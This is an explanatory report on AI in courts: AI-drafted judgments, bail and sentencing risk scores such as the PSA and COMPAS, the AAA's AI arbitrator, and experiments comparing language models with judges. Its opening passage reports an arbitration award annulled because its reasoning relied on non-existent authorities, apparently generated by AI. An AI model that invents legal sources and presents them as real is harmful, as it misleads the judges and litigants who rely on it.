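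The following month, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in a healthcare dispute and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to the University of Ottawa, the arbitrator's reasoning appeared to rely on several non-existent authorities, which the court took as a sign of possible AI use. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. The court relied on the principle that whoever decides a case must hear it, as Sookman (2026) explains in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*.

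The award and the Colombian judgment both contained false legal references, but only the award was set aside. The deletion test helps to explain why. The Colombian judgment still had a real precedent and an argument without ChatGPT's answers, while the award, once its invented authorities were removed, apparently had too little left to show that the arbitrator had decided the dispute himself.

Quebec's courts have since adopted joint guidelines that resemble Birss's practice. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to draft their reasons. In a September statement published by the Cour supérieure du Québec (2026), the province's chief justices said that such AI cannot do the judging "même en partie" (even in part). But Lee points out that judges don't have to disclose their use of these tools. The losing side will therefore rarely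 be able to tell whether the judge or a chatbot drafted the reasons, unless a citation turns out to be false.

### Testing whether a draft changes the result

Research on how judges respond to AI has concentrated on bail, sentencing and parole, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects. This is only weak evidence that AI drafts will have similarly small effects, because a draft, unlike a risk score, gives the judge reasons for the decision and saves hours of writing.

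One judge in the UK focus groups proposed a randomised trial that would give half the judges AI assistance and compare how the two groups' decisions fare on appeal. Other judges doubted that this was practical, and one joked that collecting enough data would take 500 years. If AI assistance cut successful appeals from 3% of cases to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which a busy court could provide but a supreme court couldn't. Comparing appeals would also miss many changes in decisions, because people often can't afford to appeal, and in a close case a higher court may accept either result.

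A more direct test would vary the result the draft reaches. In an invented example, 200 judges receive the same closed file about an evenly balanced dispute. Half get a competent draft that allows the claim, and half get an equally competent draft that dismisses it. Because the evidence is identical, if 70 of the first hundred allow the claim and only 45 of the second hundred do, the draft's result has shifted the share who allow it by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.

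Researchers could test whether order matters by having another 200 judges record a decision before they see either draft. If the gap shrank to 5 points, courts would have a good reason to require judges to record their decisions before reading a draft. If it stayed near 25, judges would be changing their minds after reading the draft, and the researchers would need to find out why.

A shift isn't necessarily harmful. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model followed the law more accurately than human judges who had decided the same cases, so a judge who follows a good draft may sometimes avoid a mistake. The researchers can't test this with an evenly balanced file, because neither answer is clearly wrong. They would also need to plant errors in drafts for cases with a clear legal answer, such as by omitting the precedent that decides the case, and count how many judges noticed the error.

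## Risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole

Courts have long used risk scores, unlike AI drafts, and two field trials have tested one of these scores on real defendants. The trials provide evidence on whether judges still decide for themselves when they have a score and whether the score improves their decisions.

### How a score is built

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool in the Dane County trial, is a points system based on a defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its developers seem to have estimated the weight of each of these nine factors by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded the weights to whole numbers. The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent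 crime.

The PSA scores defendants the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation, to suit its laws, resources and tolerance for risk. The same scores could therefore lead to a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in another.

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), calculates risk scores from a person's criminal record and an interview. Equivant publishes little about the formula, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods like this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real use of more advanced machine learning, by Pennsylvania's parole board, whose tool combines many decision trees. In a 2017 evaluation, the criminologist Richard Berk found that the tool's forecasts hardly changed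 how many prisoners the board released but did change which ones, and that rearrests seemed to fall.

### How well the scores predict

The usual measure of a risk score's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools ranked the reoffender higher about two times in three. Another review found values from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people.

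The AUC measures only how well a score ranks people by risk. It doesn't show whether 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend, and few studies check this. "Reoffending" in these studies usually means a new arrest or conviction, which misses unreported crime and partly reflects where the police patrol.

An invented example shows what a typical AUC means for defendants. Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released, and a tool has an AUC of 0.70. If the scores of reoffenders and others follow bell curves of equal width, three possible cut-offs give these results:

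| Cut-off for "high risk" | Labelled high risk, would reoffend | Labelled high risk, would not | Labelled low risk, would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 43 | 200 |
| Middle | 125 | 172 | 125 |
| Low | 200 | 405 | 50 |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one correctly labels 75 more reoffenders as high risk, but it also mislabels 233 more people who did not reoffend, about three for each additional reoffender. The AUC is 0.70 in every row, so a court can't use it to choose a cut-off.

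As with the 35% cut-off discussed earlier, the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Let ℓ be the harm of detaining someone needlessly, divided by the harm of releasing someone who reoffends. If detention prevents the offence and nothing else matters, detaining a person with risk p does less expected harm than releasing them when

p > ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the cut-off should be 50%. A county that treats 35% as high risk implicitly treats jailing a harmless person as only about half as bad as releasing a reoffender. Many judges would reject that weighting if asked, but the printed recommendation doesn't show it.

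Fairness between groups involves a similar choice. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The tool labels 50 people in A as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 reoffend. The label is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of those who get it reoffend. But among the people who don't reoffend, 40% in A had the label and only 10% in B. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise both measures. The dispute over COMPAS was about these two measures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that 45% of black defendants who didn't reoffend had received a higher-risk label, against 23% of white ones, and Northpointe replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups.

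### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, mentioning the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

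Loomis argued that he couldn't check a secret formula, that statistics about groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that a judge may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

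- the company keeps the weights and the method of scoring secret
- the scores are based on group data and can't single out a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin
- its developers designed it for decisions that prison authorities make after sentencing

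These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a risk score but little help in deciding what to do about it. A judge who learns that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, but not by how much, can't correct the score and can only trust it less in every case.

"Not determinative" is hard to apply because it has at least two meanings. It could mean that the score must not be enough to settle the result alone. That would bar a judge from following the score regardless of what else is in the file, as Judge Adams does with her drafts. Or it could mean that the result must not depend on the score, so that using the score is lawful only if the judge would have passed the same sentence without it.

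A risk score may have decided a Dane County bail hearing, even though the official in charge also weighed other factors. A man was accused of throwing a woman to the floor, punching her and taking her phone as she called 911, and he had missed a court date. The official called it "a close call" and chose a signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" (Associated Press, 2019). Without the score, he might well have set cash bail, since even a small influence can decide a close case. *Loomis* concerned sentencing, not bail, but a sentencing judge can face an equally close choice between prison and probation.

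The Wisconsin court seems to have meant something closer to the first reading, since it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge later said he would have imposed it anyway. The judge's statement is weak evidence, because judges can't observe what they would have done without a score they have already seen. The duty to give independent reasons is easier to check. An appeal court can strike out the score, as with ChatGPT's answers in the Colombian judgment, and ask whether the remaining reasons support the sentence. But sentencing ranges are wide enough that the same record might support four years or six, so this test wouldn't detect a score that had added two years.

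The legal scholar Norval Morris's theory of "limiting retributivism" sets a firmer limit. As *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing, describes it, the punishment an offender deserves is the maximum, and a judge may consider risk only below that maximum. A court following Morris would ask whether Loomis's offences deserved six years, regardless of his risk score. People will disagree about the answer, but they can debate it without knowing what the judge was thinking.

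### Two trials of the same score

In Dane County, staff gave the PSA to the court commissioner deciding each case, whom the published papers call the judge, whenever the case number was even. The score moved decisions slightly towards its recommendations. To find out whether that improved the decisions, researchers had to count two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released, and releasing someone who then committed one.

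Unnecessary cash bail cannot be identified in any single case, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on release. But because cases were split at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. If one group has fewer such people among those released, more of them must have received cash bail. By the preliminary counts in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and had no recorded new crime when the score was hidden, compared with 53.1% when it was visible. The estimated reduction in unnecessary cash bail is therefore about 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

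With updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or by race or sex. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but the judge's decisions matched the recommendations about as often when the judge had not been shown them.

Strictly following the score would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that the researchers gave the same nine facts, though newer models might do better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied the relative harm ℓ from a hundredth to a hundred. In their data, the score alone was not clearly better than the judge at any value, and the judge was clearly better from 1.78 upwards.

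In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) followed defendants for two years and found that the score affected release decisions for some of them. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when commissioners could see the score. But 28% of defendants in the group with visible scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Neither this difference nor those in missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness were significant.

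Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call guesses. The score may predict poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Or cash bail may not deter people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast would have had little effect, because choosing between the two made no difference for the other 95%.

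*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) raises a general objection to risk scores. A score estimates what a person will do if released without conditions, but not what they would do under cash bail. It therefore can't tell apart people whom bail would keep out of trouble, people who would reoffend either way, and people whom bail would make more likely to reoffend, perhaps because they lost a job. The paper proposes scores that compare the outcomes of each possible decision. These would be closer to what a judge needs but harder to build, because nobody can observe what the same person does both with and without bail.

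Their data come from a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool. When the tool recommended release but judges couldn't see the recommendation, they set cash bail about 80% of the time. Seeing the recommendation reduced this to about 72%. Overall agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%, a 6-point shift close to the 5.6 points in Dane County.

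The score was harsher than the judge in one place and much more lenient in the other, but it changed decisions by a similarly small amount in both. These are only two trials, and the result could be different with judges who followed the score more readily or a tool they trusted more. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) tests how judges' biases would shift the estimated effect by reassigning the Dane County cases among simulated judges and varying how readily each responds to the score.

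### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which lengthened prison stays for violent offenders. To make room for them, the state introduced risk scores to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what judges did with the scores.

One study compared offenders just below a risk-score cut-off, who received a recommendation for an alternative to prison or jail, with offenders just above it, who didn't. The two groups should be nearly identical, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

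Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders before and after the change, using ineligible offenders as a control group. They found that sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less blameworthy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had fully complied with it. A researcher who counts only reoffending would record each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a mistake, but the judge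 may have understood the risk and decided that it shouldn't determine the sentence.

Some departures from the scores are harder to defend, because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, but not in the state as a whole.

The scores may also have influenced judges for reasons unrelated to prediction. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism, because they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime. If so, the tool made it easier for judges to give sentences they already thought right, which fits assistive use better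 than replacement.

### Which overrides help

An override can add information the score lacks or introduce a mistake the score would have avoided. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to distinguish the two in bail cases, using the random assignment of cases to judges. In their 2023 working paper, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Among the judges who did worse, most overrides were no better than chance.

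Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the better judges in the published version were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misbehavior before trial. With only 62 judges, this evidence is suggestive, but it fits the idea that a judge's extra information helps only if the judge can tell which parts of it matter.

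Experiments with lay people suggest the same. In Green and Chen's 2019 study, cited earlier for its discouraging findings on oversight, participants who saw a score predicted better than those who didn't. They also wrongly judged fewer defendants, both black and white, to be a risk. They would have done even better by copying the score, but the rules on assistive use are meant to prevent that.

The most optimistic estimate comes from a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. Judges there differ in leniency and receive cases at random, so the researchers could estimate how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. If the model had chosen whom to release, crime (mostly missed court dates) could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population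 could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge.

These estimates are large, but they rest on the assumptions that nobody overrides the model and that judges were aiming only at the outcome it predicts. New York law limited judges to considering such risks, so the second assumption is more reasonable for bail there than for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac still suspect that the simulation overstates judges' errors, because reluctance to jail young people probably affects bail decisions too. Rambachan (2024) later analyzed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions where those mistakes occur would help, but whether replacing every decision would help depends on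 what one values.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review a more hopeful meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% where courts used risk tools. That would lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a tool often want to jail fewer people anyway. The Dane County trial doesn't have that problem, so its null result should carry more weight, at least for the PSA.

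### The price of overriding

Judges in both trials often departed from the tool's recommendations, which is reassuring evidence that they still make the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in such studies that judges rely too much on scores. But a score can improve a decision only by changing it. In Dane County, judges who were not shown the recommendation disagreed with it in about 30% of cases, and showing it reduced disagreement by just under a fifth. In Utah, disagreement was much more common, and showing the recommendation reduced it by about a tenth. In the remaining disagreements, the judges' overrides prevented any benefit or harm that following the tool would have brought.

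A court that bought a tool to reduce jailing may want to make judges follow it, for instance by requiring written reasons for each override. This could work because it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, but it also moves the judge towards substitutive use, since a tired judge may agree just to avoid the paperwork. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence to the tool in Virginia would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people.

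Improving judges' overrides may work better than reducing their number. A court could tell judges how the people they released against the tool's advice behaved afterwards, which few judges ever learn. It could also show judges the score only in cases where the score seems to help. In Dane County, those were cases where the defendant had fairly high scores and a violence flag, but Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that limiting the score to them would have cut the error rate by only one percentage point. The PSA seems to have been too weak there for any way of combining its scores with judges' decisions to help much.

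### India's ban and the EU's conditions

The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations would ban risk scores in court. The ban expressly covers flight risk, reoffending, bail and the credibility of witnesses, and no authority could relax it. It is striking because the regulations otherwise set a presumption in favour of AI and require courts to give written reasons for refusing a tool.

The EU allows courts to use risk scores, but the full duties for high-risk systems will apply to these scores because tools that profile people are not exempt. Article 5 of the AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. But it allows tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity, and many scores for people already accused or convicted could qualify.

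The best argument for a ban is that the alternative safeguard, a rule against determinative scores, doesn't work well. If courts can't tell whether a score was determinative in a given case, the rule can't protect any particular defendant. A ban is easier to enforce because anyone can check whether a score is in the file. It also stops courts from jailing people for what others with similar records have done. So far, a ban would give up little, since the best evidence on the PSA shows no gain in safety or liberty.

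But even if scores are banned, a judge deciding bail still has to estimate whether the defendant will come back to court, and nobody can inspect the judge's reasoning. In the Harris County study, Manchanda and colleagues found that two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A published score would at least treat those defendants alike, and researchers could measure its errors and correct them. This argument for the EU's approach is strongest for a transparent tool and weakest for one like COMPAS.

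The ban looks like the safer choice for the tools courts have now. But an absolute ban would be a drawback if a much better tool appeared, because it would presumably also stop a court from running a trial like Dane County's on live cases. The EU allows such a trial but doesn't require one. A provider has to show that its tool is suitably accurate, which is different from showing that judges make better decisions with it.

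Either law might also not cover the most common tools. India's draft describes AI as a system that "infers, learns, and generates" outputs, and the EU's definition also depends on inference. The PSA only adds up points with fixed weights, which a clerk could do by hand. If a court decided that this isn't AI, neither the ban nor the duties would apply to the simplest scores, even though these raise the same questions about cut-offs and reliance as any other score.

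## Whether judging may be handed to a machine

A judge still makes the bail decision when given a risk score, at least formally. Some systems produce the decision itself, and senior judges have begun to discuss whether courts should adopt more of them.

### Payment orders, an AI arbitrator and a robot judge that never existed

In Germany a creditor can ask a court for a payment order without suing first. Software has processed these applications for decades, and the orders need no signature. The court doesn't examine whether the debtor owes the money, and tells the debtor this in the order. The debtor has two weeks to object, and an objection can take the dispute to an ordinary court. If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can get an enforcement order, which the debtor has another two weeks to challenge. The EU's procedure for cross-border debts also lets courts examine applications automatically,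 and gives the debtor 30 days to object.

If the debtor never objects, no judge assesses the case, and the software's output settles it. The software follows fixed rules and may not count as AI, but it still replaces the judge in these cases. This is tolerable because the debtor can bring in a judge by returning a form. But silence counts as agreement, and some people stay silent because they are ill or can't understand the letter.

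The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, uses AI in cases that the parties do contest. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the service in November 2025. It covers construction disputes between two parties who argue only on paper, so nobody has to judge a witness's manner. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. A case goes through four steps:

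1. Both sides submit arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries.
2. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis.
3. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
4. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the human's part in two ways. Its web page *AI Arbitrator* says that only the human decides. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises "as needed" and finalises. The AAA added the words about revising in February 2026, but they changed little because the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) already let the arbitrator rewrite any part of the draft.

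The parties can't find out which description fits their own case. They never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't compare the draft with the final version. They also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify. The AI selects the arbitrator from the AAA's roster, though a party can object to the choice. A court set aside a Canadian award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, which discusses that award, asks how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign like a hallucination. The AAA could provide some evidence of how much arbitrators rely on the draft by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see it.

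The AAA has said it will extend the service to other industries and larger claims, but in June 2026 it still limited the service to documents-only construction cases.

Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a machine judge, never existed. In 2019 the magazine WIRED reported that the country's justice ministry wanted one for small claims of less than €7,000. The ministry denied this in 2022, saying it was not developing an AI to replace judges and was only looking for routine procedural steps to automate. CEPEJ's 2026 report is consistent with the denial, since CEPEJ knew of no fully automated decision process without human supervision.

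### Giving judges' cases to language models

Machines have decided few real disputes, so the main evidence comes from experiments. In *Judge AI*, the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. In the case, a lower court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes committed by an army he supported. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to show that he directed his help specifically at the crimes.

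Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges a precedent that supported the conviction and others one that favoured reversing it. They also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 for the unsympathetic one. The judges upheld it about 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one. The judges' percentages are rough because only a handful of judges saw each version. GPT-4o's decisions more closely resembled those of 91 law students who also took part. In 12 of 14 later runs with various models and settings, the results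 were again closer to the students' than to the judges'.

GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did, but it still upheld the conviction about three times in four when the precedent pointed towards reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards confirming lower courts' decisions, which is what appeal judges usually do. The precedent was also only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it.

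Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment that Spamann and Daniel Klerman had run on 61 federal judges. In the test case, a woman was severely injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to choose which state's law applied.

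Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party made no significant difference to the judges or the model.

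The judges' departures tended to avoid Kansas law, which had a cap. Kansas law was the expected answer for 46% of the judges, but only 31% chose it. The gap was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which left more room to avoid the cap.

### Success or failure?

These results look like a success for the machine if a judge's job is to apply the law as it stands. A defendant shouldn't go to prison because he is unlikeable, and a driver should be able to rely on a legal limit on what he owes. Legal realists would probably see the same results as a failure, because they hold that judges properly consider consequences and fairness as well as rules. On this view, judges help keep the law acceptable when they soften a rule that would cause an injustice.

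*Judge AI* considers whether GPT-4o's results show success or failure, and leans towards failure. Posner and Saran argue that if GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals, then so are law students, which few people would accept. But students could be better at following a precedent and worse at the rest of the job, such as controlling a hearing or noticing that a witness is confused. The experiment didn't test those other skills, because the participants received settled facts.

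The two experiments seem to support different readings. In the war crimes case, the judges' behaviour is hard to defend. Remorse after a war might justify a shorter sentence, but it has little bearing on whether supplying the army was a crime. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three wrote reasons that supported the opposite result.

The damages case is more favourable to the judges. Posner and Saran doubt that a South Dakota judge always erred by applying the law of the state where the accident happened, since the standard there lets a judge consider several connections and even which state has the better law. The judges may also have been right about the cap. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down because it violated the right to a jury trial. Still, a Wyoming judge who ignored a clear rule made the driver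 liable for another $500,000 that he didn't owe under the law at the time.

### A power that belongs to judges

Even a very accurate machine would face objections. One concerns legal authority:

1. Constitutions and human rights treaties give the power to settle legal disputes to judges or tribunals.
2. A machine is neither a judge nor a tribunal.
3. So a legislature can't hand that power to a machine without changing those texts.

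Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, has returned to this argument in several speeches. The European Convention on Human Rights promises a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) asked whether a machine could ever qualify as such a tribunal, and called this one of the most critical legal questions of the day. He doubts that it could, but accepts that some lawyers disagree.

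The best objection is that these texts may not require a human at every stage. The European Court of Human Rights has long let bodies that aren't independent tribunals make the first decision in many civil and minor penal matters, as long as the person can then go to a court with full power to reconsider the facts and the law. By the same reasoning, a machine might decide first if a human judge could rehear the case. The argument for requiring a human is much stronger in serious criminal cases, where the Court expects a proper tribunal from the start. But that argument doesn't show that a country would be wrong to amend its constitution to allow machine judges.

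### Someone who answers for the decision

1. Whenever a court takes away someone's money, home or liberty, somebody must answer for it.
2. A machine can't answer for anything, because nobody can discipline it, remove it from office or hold it to its word.
3. So a person must make the decision.

A person or institution can answer for a decision without making it, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A government could be liable for its automated court's errors, just as CEPEJ wants the state to pay for damage that generative AI causes in the justice system. Human judges also answer for less than the argument suggests. In many countries a litigant can't sue a judge over a mistaken judgment, and the usual remedy is an appeal. A legislature could also allow appeals against a machine's decisions. Under the AAA's rules, the arbitrator who signs an award can't be liable for it.

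A better version of the argument is about reasons. A judge who says she rejected a claim because a letter arrived late commits herself to that reason, and the parties can expect her to apply it to the next late letter. A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached the result, but the judges in the war crimes experiment also left out of their explanations what seems to have influenced their decisions. The difference between people and machines may therefore be smaller than it looks. Researchers can at least run the same case through a model a hundred times to see what changes its answer.

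### A hearing before a person

A third argument is that a losing party is owed a hearing as well as a correct result, and a hearing requires a listener who can understand what losing a child or a home would mean to her. If only another person can understand that, only a person may decide. Vos makes the related point that machines arguably can't fully reproduce human emotion, empathy and insight.

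Much human judging doesn't meet this standard. The Utah bail judges held no hearings, and a judge with forty cases in a morning can't listen to anyone for long. If being understood is what matters, a hurried judge with a machine's help may do no better than a machine alone.

People's sense of fairness may also depend less on understanding than the argument assumes. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that members of the public rated human judges' decisions as fairer than AI decisions. The gap shrank when the AI gave people a hearing and a decision that was easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come mostly from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness, and less from doubts about whether the judge understood the litigant.

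Surveys can't refute the argument, since someone might be owed a human listener whether or not she wants one. But a duty she would happily waive is a weak reason to deny her an automated decision in a dispute over a washing machine. It is a much better reason in a custody case, where the decision may depend on what a parent's fear or affection means.

### Discretion and mercy

1. The law gives judges discretion because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.
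2. A machine can act only on what someone has specified.
3. So a machine can't exercise discretion, and it can't show mercy, which means departing from a deserved penalty for reasons no rule contains.

The second premise was reasonable for older software but is false for language models, which can respond to details that nobody listed. GPT-5 applied South Dakota's open standard as reliably as Wyoming's rule. Some other models Posner and Saran tested, including Llama 4 Maverick, avoided the damages cap much as the judges did.

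The experiments do suggest a narrower worry, that a model may not let sympathy affect its decisions even when told to. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's good qualities and then dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it changed its justification but still upheld the conviction every time. Later models could be easier to steer. But then whoever writes the instructions would decide how much mercy every defendant gets, which looks more like legislation than like a judge's response to one person.

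Human mercy has its own problem, since people don't share it out evenly, as the racial gap in Virginia judges' leniency showed.

### Huq and Volokh

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that arguments of this kind establish a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for one: that humans decide more accurately, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions aren't sufficiently reasoned or individualized, and that they harm people outside the case. He finds none of them sufficient. In most cases, he thinks, a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would do more to reduce unfairness and discrimination.

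Huq's proposal suits predictions, because researchers can compare a tool's estimates with what defendants later do. It is harder to apply to a contract dispute, where no later event shows whether the judge read the contract correctly. Huq wrote before language models could draft a judgment, and mainly about machine-learning tools that make predictions.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, also an American legal scholar, offers a test for that kind of decision. He imagines a program that regularly beats human judges in contests to write the most persuasive opinion. If it is also secure against hacking, he argues, we should in principle accept it as a judge, because the quality of the opinions matters, not the process that produces them. We already accept human judges' decisions without being able to see into their minds. Persuasiveness is an attractive measure because lawyers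 often disagree about the right answer but can still recognise a well-argued opinion.

But an opinion can persuade its readers because it leaves something out. If an AI judgment doesn't mention a letter that defeats the claim, a panel that reads only the judgment may admire it. Volokh's contest would work better if the panel also had the file and both sides' arguments. Even then, the panel could miss an improper influence on the decision. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote conventional legal reasons, and Spamann and Klöhn had to vary the defendant's character to find that it mattered. A machine should also have to pass a test that varies facts that shouldn't affect the outcome before it is allowed to judge.

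### Delay, cost and consistency

The practical case for letting machines judge starts with court delays. Vos says nobody can really tell him why AI shouldn't assess damages for personal injury, which courts work out largely by comparison with earlier awards. He estimates that AI would take a couple of minutes, while a hearing and a decision might take two years. He also estimates that England and Wales have about 15 million civil disputes a year, and expects more claims now that chatbots can write them for free. Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, adds that most people will accept rougher justice in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions.

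The AAA reports more modest early figures, with cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. Its rules help explain why the time saving isn't larger. Without extensions or a counterclaim, the two sides have up to 40 business days to agree to the process and file their arguments. The award is due within five business days after they comment on the AI's summaries, so removing the human arbitrator would save about a week at most. A machine would save far more time in a court where people wait months for a judge, though hiring more judges would also shorten the wait.

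Machines could also treat similar cases alike. The Harris County magistrates often disagreed about similar defendants, whereas GPT-5 never varied in the damages case. But Posner and Saran cite research in which some models changed their answer to the same legal question up to half the time.

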